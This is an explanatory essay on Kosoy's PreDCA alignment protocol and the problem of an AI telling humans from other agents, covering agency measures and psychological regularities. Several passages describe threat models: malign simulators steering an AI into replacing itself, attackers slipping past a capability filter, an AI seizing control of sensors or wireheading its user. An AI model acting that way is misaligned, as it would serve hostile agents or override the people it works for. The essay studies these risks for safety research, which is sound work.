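# Criteria for recognising human minds among possible agents

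## Why a machine would need to tell humans from other agents

A human criterion is a test for whether an agent is human, given a description of that agent. The need for one comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some proposals have the AI infer its goal from the people it should serve, instead of programming the goal in. The AI must then find those people in its own model of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of agency, posed the problem in this form in her 2022 protocol PreDCA.

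Classical theories of AI describe the world from the AI's own position, as a stream of its actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, instead used hypotheses about physical states and about which computations the universe executes. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*), Kosoy explained that the AI knows its own source code, searches a hypothetical universe for the place where that code runs, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. Such a model gives neither the AI nor anyone else a privileged place. The difficulty is that it lists particles or running programs without labelling any of them "human".

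Pointing a camera at a person does not define where that person begins and ends. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks whether the boundary lies at the muscles, the surface of the brain, or the surface of the cortex alone. If engineers wire a person's muscles to sensors, the AI may learn to refer to the sensors rather than the person. An AI that serves whatever moves a sensor has a reason to take control of that sensor.

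### Agents, goals and simplicity

An agent, in this setting, is a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully describe as pursuing a goal. A cat stalking a bird is an agent in this sense, but a rock is not. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action for every history of observations and actions, including histories that never happen. The cat's policy includes what it would do if the bird turned round, even if the bird never does. A utility function scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goal, so for the cat a caught bird scores higher than an empty lawn.

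A well-known problem with inferring a utility function from behaviour is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives the highest value to exactly that behaviour and zero to any other. Suppose a driver uses a different street each morning, always the one with the least traffic. "She wants to arrive early" explains her choices. A list of two hundred streets in the right order also explains them, but it is a worse explanation because it is so long.

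Description length makes that complaint precise. The description length of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have a very short description (print "01" half a million times), but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Kosoy's method penalises each candidate utility function by its description length and favours functions that the agent's policy serves better than most other policies would. Her g-measure quantifies how well the agent's policy does in that comparison.

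Whether this works is still disputed. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can infer a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy thinks the simplicity penalty answers them, though her conjecture about the uniqueness of the inferred function was false as stated. She also rejects the objection that humans are too irrational to have utility functions. People often change an irrational habit when they learn they have it, and she takes this as a sign that the habit came from noise or limited computing power rather than from what they wanted.

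A simplicity prior favours shorter hypotheses about the whole world in the same way. Before any evidence comes in, it gives a hypothesis of length K bits a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable. The standard example is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It covers every possible program. To predict the digit after 0101, one adds up the weights of all programs that print 01010, does the same for 01011, and compares the sums.

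*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the weights depend on the programming language used to measure length, and that no computer can calculate them exactly. Versions built on different languages do converge as data accumulate, and computable approximations exist, but the paper argues that these facts don't justify calling the method universal. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, likewise holds that there is no universal prior, because any prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. So the initial probability of a strange hypothesis depends partly on a choice the designers make.

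### PreDCA step by step

The name stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. Kosoy later renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, and then Computational Superimitation. Suppose that an engineer starts an AI in her workshop while her cat sleeps beside the power cable, and that an intelligent alien lives near a distant star. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI first works out which programs the universe is running and which of them are agents. It then carries out the three steps in the protocol's original name.

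**Detection.** A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI's code from ever running by following a different policy. The engineer, the cat and the alien are all precursors, because the engineer could have left the switch alone, the cat could have gnawed through the cable, and the alien could have invaded Earth a thousand years ago. An earthquake could also have flattened the workshop, but it is not a precursor because it is not an agent. An agent that the AI itself creates cannot be a precursor either, because that agent's existence depends on what the AI does. The AI therefore cannot build some easily satisfied creature and adopt it as its master. The definition also removes the incentive to tamper with the engineer's wishes, since only the engineer as she was before any tampering counts.

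The definition of a precursor gives no usable answer when a hypothesis implies with certainty that the engineer starts the AI, because supposing that she does not start it then produces a contradiction. Kosoy addresses this by also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis that are nearly as simple but leave the engineer's choice open. Kosoy still counted possible conceptual holes in the definition among her main worries about the protocol.

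The AI now has to classify the agents, keeping the engineer and dropping the cat and the alien. Kosoy suggested that the test could draw on how capable each agent is, how much computing power it has, a very rough model of the human brain from neuroscience, and whatever people know by then about other AIs.

To assist humans, the AI infers the utility function of every precursor it has classed as human, combines these functions and acts to raise the combined score. It must also combine them across hypotheses, which may contain different people with different wishes. It could put all the utility functions on a common scale, or hold a vote on the policy in which each hypothesis is weighted by its prior probability.

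Taken literally, the list of human precursors could include everyone who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. Kosoy therefore added a way to identify the user by causal closeness to the AI, and the 2023 version relies on it. In that version, the AI identifies all agents in each hypothesis and picks out the user, discarding the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one. It then infers the user's utility function and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents this as an informal statement of what the AI should optimise, and the algorithm has yet to be developed. It still lists other AIs, aliens and animals as agents the AI should not serve.

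### The malign simulation hypothesis

A rough classifier might be enough if the cat were the only agent to exclude. More dangerous agents appear in malign simulation hypotheses, in which a hostile agent simulates the AI's world, and so produces everything the AI observes, in order to steer the AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that a simplicity prior may give these hypotheses a great deal of weight, even though they sound implausible.

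Kosoy went through the reasoning in Filan's interview. An AI that describes the world from its own viewpoint needs more than the laws of physics. It also needs bridge rules, which translate the positions of particles or the values of fields into the pixels of its camera. The laws may be short, but the bridge rules are enormously complicated. Now imagine intelligent beings in some other universe with simple laws. They simulate our AI and write its observations into a feature of their own physics that is easy to describe, something like a row of electron spins. The hypothesis that the AI lives in their simulation needs only their laws and a short instruction for reading off the spins. If that saves a hundred bits, the hypothesis starts out 2<sup>100</sup> times as probable as the ordinary one, a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Ordinary observation will not correct this, because the simulators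 take care to reproduce ordinary observations. (The hundred bits are Kosoy's illustration. Nobody has measured the saving.)

Once the AI is convinced, the simulators control what it expects to happen next. They can make it predict a catastrophe that it can prevent only by replacing itself with a program they designed. The prediction is false in our universe, but the AI will have replaced itself before it could find this out.

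In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu tried to estimate the quantities in this argument. He used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules, as a model of a very simple universe. He guessed that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe that gives rise to goal-directed beings, together with a place from which to read their output. He also guessed that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes, so the beings' universe would take up a tiny part of the length that any adequate hypothesis needs. His answer to one objection seems stronger than these guesses. The objection is that a program which predicts faithfully and later turns hostile must be longer than one which stays faithful. Xu replies that the program contains simple laws and the hostility arises from the beings' own reasoning as it runs, so it needs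 no instruction to turn hostile.

The argument depends on several demanding assumptions. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, in which a sceptic is partly persuaded, finds no obvious logical flaw in it but lists what must hold. The other universe must be simple yet evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and the resulting civilisation must have vast computing power and care very much about influencing universes it can never physically reach. The paper concludes that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

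Switching to another prior may not remove the worry. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that the same conclusion follows from a more general argument that doesn't involve the Solomonoff prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the problem for AI systems trained only to predict. A system that gives high prior probability to being in a simulation could keep believing it whatever conditions its users set. One hope in that paper is that models won't keep track of the possibility because training never rewards them for doing so.

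Kosoy has a more ambitious hope, that the bird's-eye view removes the problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that two agents who both reason from that view, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will end up with similar beliefs. A simulation good enough to fool an AI that watches its user closely would have to simulate the user too, so the user should take the simulation as seriously as the AI does. If the conjecture holds, PreDCA might need no filter for malign hypotheses. But it is unproved, so the classifier still has to catch the simulators. Kosoy also concedes a possible loophole, that simulators might need only a crude copy of the user, which the user would not recognise as themself.

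### What the classifier must do

PreDCA offers a neat handle on them. Whoever runs a simulation could have declined to run it, so within a malign simulation hypothesis the simulator should turn up among the AI's precursors. If the classifier flags the simulator, the AI throws out the whole hypothesis. Kosoy accordingly asked for a classifier with three possible outputs and set a requirement for each:

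- Humans come out "benign".
- Most malign simulation hypotheses, by probability mass, contain at least one precursor that comes out "malign".
- Non-human agents in the AI's causal past, if the world is not a simulation, come out "irrelevant". Animals and earlier AIs belong here.

The classifier does not need to recognise every hostile agent, provided it catches at least one in each of the hypotheses that carry most of the weight. Missing one simple hypothesis could matter more than missing a thousand far-fetched ones. The requirement about animals is needed because, if the classifier labelled cats "malign", the AI would discard every hypothesis with a cat among its precursors, including the correct one.

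Aliens are harder to classify. In Kosoy's outline, a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI is grounds for discarding a hypothesis. But an alien that could have invaded and never did is a real agent in the AI's causal past, and should be classified as "irrelevant". A test based only on minds may be unable to distinguish this bystander from an alien simulator, because the two might have very similar minds and differ only in what they are doing.

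One of Kosoy's main concerns was whether the classifier could be built at all. She said she had no concrete plan for it because it needs inputs from outside computer science. In 2023 she still expected to connect her theory of agents with brain science only later, once the theory was much more mature.

### Human, person, conscious

The question of whether a being is human is easy to confuse with whether it is a person or whether it is conscious. Being human depends on what kind of creature it is, or what kind of mind it has. Being a person is a matter of standing, such as having rights or being accountable for what it does. Being conscious means having experiences at all.

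Even in ordinary cases, a being can be human, a person or conscious without being all three. The engineer under deep anaesthesia is human and a person but probably not conscious. Her cat is very likely conscious but is not human, and few legal systems would treat it as a person. The alien might be a conscious person in every sense that matters to ethics without being human. An emulation, a program that reproduces the functioning of a particular brain, is harder to classify because it could have a human mind but no human body.

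PreDCA only has to determine whether an agent is human. Evidence that an animal feels pain does not make it a precursor whom the protocol should obey, but a being classified as not human may still have interests that matter. The designers' decision to serve only humans needs its own ethical defence, because the classifier can carry out that decision but not justify it.

### Two kinds of error

A false accept is a non-human agent that the criterion classifies as human. A false reject is a human whom it classifies as non-human. Loosening a criterion usually reduces false rejects but increases false accepts, and the harm from each error depends on who is involved.

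If the AI mistakes the cat for a human, it gives some weight to warm radiators and tuna alongside the engineer's wishes, which might be tolerable. If it mistakes a simulator for a human, it keeps a hostile hypothesis and, under that hypothesis, serves the simulator. Under the three-way scheme, the AI can also make a mistake other than a false accept, by classing a simulator as "irrelevant". It then doesn't serve the simulator, but unless another precursor reveals that the hypothesis is hostile, the AI keeps it and the simulator continues to choose what the AI expects to see.

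A false reject under the original protocol removes one person's goals from the sum. It can do more damage under the 2023 version, in which the AI discards any hypothesis where it finds no user. If the AI failed to recognise its only user, it would discard the true hypothesis and choose among false ones.

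## Capability and computing power as a first filter

Capability is the first criterion on Kosoy's list of those the classifier could use. An agent that can simulate a whole world to trick an AI is presumably much better at achieving its goals than any human. The AI could therefore score each precursor's capability on Kosoy's g-measure and class an agent as human only if its score falls within the human range.

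### How the g-measure works

The g-measure compares what an agent does with what it might have done instead. Take an agent G and a candidate utility function U. Draw other policies at random, imagine each of them controlling G's body in turn, and see how often the substitute serves U at least as well as G's own policy does. The rarer that is, the higher the score:

g(G|U) = −log<sub>2</sub> Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*) ]

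Here G\* is the agent's policy and π is a random one. The symbol ⌈G⌉ stands for the agent's boundary, across which its observations come in and its actions go out. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility that would result if π were running inside that boundary. The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent. At least one summary of PreDCA reverses this probability, describing it as the chance that a random policy does worse, which would give the best agents scores close to zero.

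Suppose the engineer's cat makes ten yes-or-no decisions while stalking a bird. If we ignore what she sees along the way, she has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible policies. Suppose these are all equally likely, and that 8 of them, including her own, do at least as well as hers at catching the bird. The probability of picking one of those 8 is 8/1,024, or 1/128, so g is 7 bits.

Kosoy's penalty for long goals then comes off the score, and g(G|U) − K(U) measures how much of an agent G is. If "catch the bird" takes 5 bits to describe, the cat's agency is 2 bits. (A real goal would take far more than 5 bits. The small numbers only keep the arithmetic easy.)

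The AI also uses this difference to decide which goal to attribute, giving each utility function a probability proportional to 2<sup>g − K(U)</sup>. Perhaps the cat only wants to stay in the shade, which takes 4 bits to describe. If 256 of the 1,024 policies keep her at least as shaded as her own does, g is 2 bits for that goal and her agency is −2. Her agency is 4 bits higher for the bird, so the AI considers that goal 16 times as probable.

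### The goal of doing exactly this

The penalty for long goals also seems to deal with the goal "do exactly what the cat did". Only the cat's own policy achieves it, so g is 10 bits. But specifying one policy among 1,024 also takes about 10 bits, so her agency is about zero.

This breaks down when the behaviour itself is simple. Suppose a warning light makes 1,000 choices between on and off by following a 50-bit program. "Do exactly this" now takes only about 50 bits to describe, because the description can include the program. If all 2<sup>1,000</sup> patterns are equally likely, only one of them matches, so g is 1,000 bits. The light's agency comes out at roughly 1,000 − 50 = 950 bits, which would make it a strong agent whose only goal is to produce its own blinking pattern.

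Kosoy avoids this result by drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, which gives policies with shorter programs higher probability. If the light's pattern has a 50-bit program, its probability is about 2<sup>−50</sup>, so g falls to about 50 bits and the light's agency to about zero.

Simplicity weighting also limits how large g can be. The policies that do at least as well as an agent always include the agent's own, and a policy with description length K has a weight of about 2<sup>−K</sup>. So g can't be much larger than the description length of the agent's own policy, whatever the goal.

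### Kosoy's later measure

The original g-measure needs someone to supply a goal before it gives a number. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* Kosoy replaced it with the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, which searches over goals by itself:

g(π) = sup<sub>U, M</sub> [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that are expected to do at least as well as π on the goal U. M is a programming language, and the simplicity prior built on it represents the agent's beliefs about the world. For each goal and set of beliefs, the calculation takes the length of the shortest policy that performs at least as well as the agent and subtracts the length of the goal and beliefs together. ADAM is the highest result across all goals and beliefs.

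Suppose, using invented figures, that the shortest program that plays chess as well as a certain grandmaster takes 100,000 bits, and that the rules of chess, the instruction to win and the grandmaster's beliefs about opponents together take 6,000. Her score is then at least the difference, 94,000 bits, and a different goal might raise it further. Including beliefs improves the measure, because a competent navigator with a bad chart will look incompetent to anyone who judges her by the true coastline.

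Kosoy also described a variant that searches over goals in the same way but keeps the original probability. Up to a constant, it never gives a higher score than ADAM, because the shortest equally good policy alone contributes 2<sup>−K</sup> to that probability and any further policies can only increase it. Nobody knows whether the two measures agree up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM because she can show more about it.

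AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, gets an infinite score. A policy that a computer can carry out scores at most about the length of its own description, and Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in that description that contribute to agency. A machine with n internal states can score at most on the order of n log n, so thermostats and vending machines score low. Kosoy conjectures that randomness doesn't raise the score much. A machine that acts on coin tosses has a very long description, but she expects few of those bits to serve any goal.

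### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier defined a measure of a policy's intelligence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as the policy's expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, which is in effect its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest score.

Kosoy objects that the result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market, and one agent scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market while another does the reverse. If the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the market 12, the maze counts four times as much, and the agents' weighted averages are 0.74 and 0.26. In a language that swaps the two lengths, the second agent ranks higher.

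ADAM also depends on the language, but less seriously. Changing the language changes description lengths by at most a constant, and because ADAM's score is in bits, the score also changes by at most a constant. This may hardly matter for an agent that scores in the millions. In Legg and Hutter's measure, however, the description length is in an exponent, so a change of ten bits makes an environment about a thousand times more or less important. The change in ADAM's scores could still matter to a criterion for human minds if the human range turned out to be narrow and the new language shifted some agents' scores more than others.

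She also objects that Legg and Hutter fix the goal in advance by treating reward as something the agent receives along with its observations. If the engineer is placed in front of a screen that awards points, she may ignore it and phone her sister. She would then get a low score even if the call went well. A criterion for human minds built on this measure would mostly pick out agents who care about the assigned reward.

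### Computing power

The ceiling on g is a problem at the top of the scale, where the filter is most needed. A planner that tries every possible plan and picks the best can be a very short program. It may need more steps than there are atoms in the galaxy, but K measures only the program's length.

A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* worked this out for approximations to AIXI in which one parameter sets how thoroughly the planner searches. Feeding a small parameter into a very fast-growing function produces an enormous search. The planner becomes almost ideal while its program hardly grows, so ADAM may give it a modest score. The argument was heuristic, but Kosoy agreed that it was important. She regards the present ADAM as a toy model for this reason, and wants to replace K with a measure of complexity that also takes computation into account.

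Ignoring running time could be a serious fault in a human criterion. Nobody knows a short description of any person's policy, so the ceiling for humans is probably high. A brute-force planner a few thousand bits long might score well below them. A filter that only set a maximum would let the planner through, and one that also set a minimum might exclude it for the wrong reason, along with vending machines. Adding the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length would help. A 3,000-bit planner that needed 2<sup>50,000</sup> steps would then count as 53,000 bits long, and its ceiling would rise accordingly.

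The AI could also examine an agent's computing power directly, which was Kosoy's second suggestion for the classifier. Her work on metacognitive agents offers one way to define computing power precisely. Besides its senses and muscles, such an agent has an internal interface through which it can run programs and see the results. Its computing power is defined by which programs it can run there and how fast. Kosoy uses this idea to explain how an AI could pursue a person's goals better than the person does, by running computations faster or running some that the person can't. She speculates that the model may also fit conscious human reasoning, and that a suitable version of ADAM would treat part of our inner life as input and output at this interface. If so, measured limits on human information processing could suggest where to set the maximum.

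The result of this test depends on where the AI draws the boundary of the agent. The engineer may be sitting at a terminal connected to a data centre. If the AI draws the boundary around her body, the data centre is part of her surroundings and she passes. If the boundary includes the data centre, she has the computing power of an attacker and fails. However, the narrower boundary would also allow an alien with a brain like ours and a computer the size of a planet to pass.

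*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises two problems with the underlying framework that would affect any such measurement. One is that the framework does not define how many times the universe runs a given computation. An AI would therefore have trouble adding up an agent's operations, though it might still consider which computations the agent can perform.

Another argument in the critique is that Kosoy's test for whether a program is running instead detects whether the universe contains information about the program's output. For example, one program might search for a proof that some set of axioms is consistent, while another searches for a contradiction in them. If one succeeds, the other can't. A universe that runs only the first therefore contains information about the second, so the AI may conclude that both are running and credit an agent with computations that nobody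 carried out.

### What the filter would catch

A superintelligence that runs a simulation to steer one decision by one AI should score far above any person, provided the measure takes computation into account. It could not lower its score just by acting clumsily, because if clumsiness helps it capture the AI, the clumsiness serves its goal and its g for that goal stays high.

But the AI has to find that goal. A mother who plays chess with her small son and loses on purpose has a g close to zero on "win the game", since almost any random policy does at least as well. She may score highly on "let him enjoy winning". An AI could underrate an attacker in the same way by attributing the wrong goal to it.

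Even with the right goal, g doesn't measure how much an agent could do if it had to. A superintelligence that wanted only to avoid losing at noughts and crosses would get the same score as an attentive adult, because any attentive adult can play the game perfectly. An attacker with an easy enough goal could likewise score within the human range.

Nobody has measured that range, or even the g of one person, partly because no program can calculate K for every object. Finding a short description sets an upper limit on K, but a shorter one may exist. ADAM subtracts one description length from another, so using the shortest descriptions found so far could make the score too high or too low. PreDCA doesn't require exact values, and the AI could improve its estimates as it learned more, but designers would still have to choose the limits of the range. Kosoy also leaves open whether the protocol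 should model people as seeing the world from their own position or from a bird's-eye view. Scores measured under one model might not apply under the other.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define a more practical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It applies to causal models and to Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. They adapt it from a method for inferring goals from behaviour and provide algorithms to compute it. It might give a first estimate of people's goal-directedness in small, well-defined tasks, but scoring an unknown agent within a hypothesis about the whole universe is much harder.

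The lower limit of the human capability range may not exclude animals. The g-measure scores agents on how well they achieve their own goals, and cats are good at getting what they want, so the engineer's cat could well fall inside the human range. The classifier should label her "irrelevant", but her capability may not distinguish her from a human. In a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mentions a related risk. If designers set the ADAM threshold wrongly, or overlook another agent in the room with the user, the result could be an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist's experiment merges him with an insect.

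Other agents could pass because they really are about as capable as we are, such as an AI built to work at roughly human level. Thousands of aliens, none of them brighter than the engineer, might also work together on a malign simulation. If the AI scored each alien separately, they could all fall within the range.

Such cases are hard to dismiss because there are so many hypotheses. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that attackers can resemble humans as closely as the AI's search through hypotheses allows, so a model of human cognition would have to be very precise to keep them out. A single number, such as a measure of capability, is much easier to match than a model of cognition. In Kosoy's illustration, a malign hypothesis starts with 2<sup>100</sup> times the weight of the ordinary one. If a filter removed all but a billionth of the weight of such hypotheses, the remainder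 would still outweigh the ordinary hypothesis by a factor of about 2<sup>70</sup>. Unless the bird's-eye view removes this advantage, as Kosoy hopes, other tests would have to do much of the filtering alongside a capability filter.

### Whether people have utility functions

All of this assumes that a person has a utility function the AI can score her against. Critics often object that people are too inconsistent to have one. Someone might choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and no utility function can represent those choices.

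The g-measure can be computed even for an inconsistent agent, since the formula works for any policy and any utility function. The tea drinker scores lower on a given goal if her circular choices let more policies do as well as hers. The objection matters more later, when PreDCA takes the best-fitting utility function and acts on it.

Kosoy argues that people correct their irrational habits once they notice them, and she suspects that much of the research on irrational behaviour doesn't replicate. Her main reply in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that when we ask whether an AI is aligned, meaning safe or good, we already assume that people have more or less well-defined values and can choose according to them. She grants that this is an approximation, but compares it to the Sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though there is no exact fact about which particles belong to the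 Sun.

People may also be made up of several agents with different aims, or have preferences that change over time. Many people, for example, would take a small reward today over a larger one tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both rewards were a year away. Kosoy accepts that the theory might have to be extended to cover these possibilities. She also thinks the different agents might cooperate well enough to behave as one. She starts with the simplest model and complicates it only once she understands it well and it clearly fails.

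This seems a good answer to anyone who finds talk of human values meaningless. It helps the classifier less, because nobody can yet say how badly the best-fitting utility function misdescribes a particular person, whereas an astronomer can estimate the error in a centre of mass.

Kosoy acknowledges a similar difficulty. The AI can presumably infer a utility function exactly only in the limit of very high agency, but an agent at that limit already acts optimally and needs no help. For anyone with a finite score, errors in the inferred function might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

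The preference for short descriptions could make those errors worse. Imagine that the engineer's behaviour serves two goals equally well, with a g of 400 bits on each. One is to have pleasant states in her brain, which takes 100 bits to describe, and the other is to have the life she would choose after long reflection, which takes 160. (These numbers are invented too.) The AI would consider the first goal 2<sup>60</sup> times as probable as the second, and might try to wire her to a machine that keeps her brain in permanent pleasure.

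## Regularities of human perception, memory and choice

Besides capability, a classifier could test for finer regularities that psychologists have measured in how people perceive, remember and choose. A regularity is a good signature of humans if it appears in nearly every human and in few other agents. The AI could check for such a signature in the engineer without bringing her into a laboratory, because her policy already includes how she would respond to any experiment.

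### Weber's law

Suppose the engineer holds a 100-gram weight and can just tell that a 110-gram weight is heavier. If she starts with a kilogram, she will need about 100 extra grams before she notices a difference. The smallest difference a person can detect grows in proportion to the starting amount:

ΔI / I = c

Here I is the starting amount, ΔI is the smallest detectable difference, and c is the Weber fraction, which is 0.1 in this example. Gustav Fechner explained the law by supposing that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. On his account, going from one kilogram to two feels like the same increase as going from two to four.

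The law also covers judgements of number. Someone who can only just tell, without counting, that seven dots are more than five has a Weber fraction of (7 − 5)/5 = 0.4. *Why do we differ in number sense?* gives values that fall from 1.0 at six months of age to 0.11 in adulthood. But *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018) pooled more than 68 studies and found averages for young adults ranging from below 0.1 to above 0.6. Such a wide spread among similar people suggests that the result depends heavily on the test.

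Comparisons between species therefore need the same test for each. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, compared experiments in which humans, macaques and crows saw a set of dots, waited briefly, and then responded when another set contained the same number. The dots appeared too briefly for the humans to count. For sets of 4 to 30 dots, 20 adults had an average Weber fraction of 0.55, as did two macaques. Two crows averaged 1.42, though Nieder thinks this was partly because the non-matching sets in the crows' test were so far from the correct number that the crows did not need to be precise. The same crows had earlier scored 0.49 with sets of two to five dots.

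Even bees judge number roughly as Weber's law predicts. The law isn't exact in any species, since the smallest noticeable difference, as a fraction of the amount, often changes for very small and very large amounts. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) proposes that the law emerges whenever a system chooses among options that suppress one another. If that is right, the law could appear in agents that share no ancestor with us. The human fraction doesn't help much in recognising a human mind either, because macaques share it.

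### Limits of memory

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated its capacity at about four items, where an item can be a single digit or a familiar group of digits such as 1066. Individual capacity varies around that average, and monkeys also have a limited visual working memory.

Cowan's limit of four items in working memory is probably not a fixed number of slots, which makes it a less convenient signature of a human mind. It may describe typical performance on a typical test better than it describes the mind. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) review evidence that people can divide the capacity flexibly, keeping either a few items precisely or more items vaguely. Other work they review suggests that people adjust the total capacity according to how much good performance is worth to them.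 Laboratory tests may also underestimate the capacity, because their arrays of shapes and colours don't resemble anything people normally have to remember.

Memory over longer periods fades quickly at first and then more slowly. A power function captures this shape. If the chance of recalling a fact after t days is (1 + t)<sup>−0.5</sup>, it falls to a half after 3 days, to a quarter after 15 and to an eighth after 63. (The exponent is only an illustration. The real rate depends on the material, how well the person learned it and how the experimenter tests recall.)

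It makes sense for memory to work like this because a name that came up this morning is more likely to come up again tomorrow than one last heard a decade ago. John Anderson and Robert Milson built a model of memory that keeps information ready according to how likely it is to be needed, and stops searching when the likely gain no longer justifies the effort. Lieder and Griffiths report that the model correctly predicted how the frequency, recency and spacing of practice affect recall. Any agent with limited time to search its memory would benefit from forgetting in roughly this pattern if recent things tend to recur in its world, and many animals face the same problem.

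### Speed against accuracy

People who decide faster make more mistakes, for example when judging whether more of the moving dots on a screen are going right or left. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes this trade-off mathematically.

1. A running total of evidence starts at zero.
2. At each moment she gets a noisy impression of the dots. An impression of movement to the right raises the total and an impression of movement to the left lowers it.
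3. If most dots really are going right, the total drifts upwards at an average rate v. A clearer display gives a higher v. Noise of strength s makes the total wander on the way.
4. She answers "right" if the total reaches +a, and "left" if it reaches −a.

The threshold a represents her caution. Her chance of being correct is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2va/s²</sup>), and her average decision time is (a/v) tanh(va/s²). If v and s are both 1 and time is measured in seconds, a threshold of 1 gives 88 per cent correct answers in an average of 0.76 seconds. Doubling the threshold raises accuracy to 98 per cent but increases the average decision time to 1.93 seconds.

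These parameters have no typical human value, because v depends on the display, a depends on what is at stake, and both differ between people. Monkeys trained on the moving-dot task show the same trade-off. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proved that for a choice between two options, no other procedure reaches a required accuracy sooner. An alien that has to choose on noisy evidence and has other uses for its time therefore has a reason to decide in the same way.

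The proof doesn't explain where people set the threshold. One can calculate the threshold a that would earn the most points per minute over a long series of trials, but Lieder and Griffiths cite work showing that people wait for more evidence than that threshold requires. Such excess caution might distinguish an agent from others that make the same trade-off, although nobody seems to have tested this.

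### Losses and gambles

Loss aversion means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In a simple model, a gain of x is worth x and a loss of x is worth −λx, where λ is often estimated at about 2. A coin toss in which the engineer wins 150 dollars or loses 100 pays her 25 dollars on average, but with λ = 2 its value to her is ½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25, so she declines. Estimates of λ vary with the person, the stakes and the method, and some critics argue that a preference for the status quo explains many of the same choices. Experimenters have also reported something like loss aversion in capuchin monkeys, but the interpretation of those results is disputed.

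Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They compared people's choices with expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Many people prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and the same people often prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This pattern, called the certainty effect, is inconsistent with expected utility theory. The second pair of options is the first with every probability divided by four, which can't change which option has the higher expected utility, so no utility function produces both choices.

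Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the original 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. When they pooled the countries, 15 of the 17 questions showed a clear preference, always in the same direction as in the original, although 77 per cent of the effects within countries were weaker. Of the 13 comparisons between pairs of questions on which the theory was based, 12 replicated. The weakest effect was the reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk when they stand to gain take risks when they stand to lose. It replicated in 73 per cent of the country-level tests, while the other five effects appeared in all 19 countries. The questions did not measure λ, the degree of loss aversion, so the results support prospect theory in general more than any particular value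 of λ.

These effects mostly replicate, despite Kosoy's doubts about research on irrational behaviour. The survey is also slightly relevant to her claim that people correct irrational habits once they notice them. People who already knew about loss aversion were a little less likely to choose as prospect theory predicts in two of the 13 comparisons, and no different in the rest. But people can know about loss aversion without noticing their own inconsistency, so her claim could still be true.

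The results for individuals are less encouraging for a classifier, because a pattern that is very reliable across a group can still be missing in the person the AI is trying to recognise. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices, but expected utility theory could also account for almost half of those. People most often made five choices that only prospect theory could explain. In an earlier study by Philip Millroth and colleagues, the most common number was two, and nobody showed all nine of the paradoxes they tested.

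### Discounting the future

Most people prefer a reward now to the same reward later. The hyperbolic formula for the present value V of an amount A after a delay D is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose k is 0.1 a day and the engineer can have 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in 20 days. The 100 dollars are worth 100/(1 + 2) = 33.3 to her today, so she takes the 50.

If we delay both payments by 60 days, the 50 dollars are worth 50/(1 + 6) = 7.1 and the 100 dollars, now 80 days away, are worth 100/(1 + 8) = 11.1, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. As the dates approach, her preference reverses when the smaller payment is 10 days away and both are worth 25.

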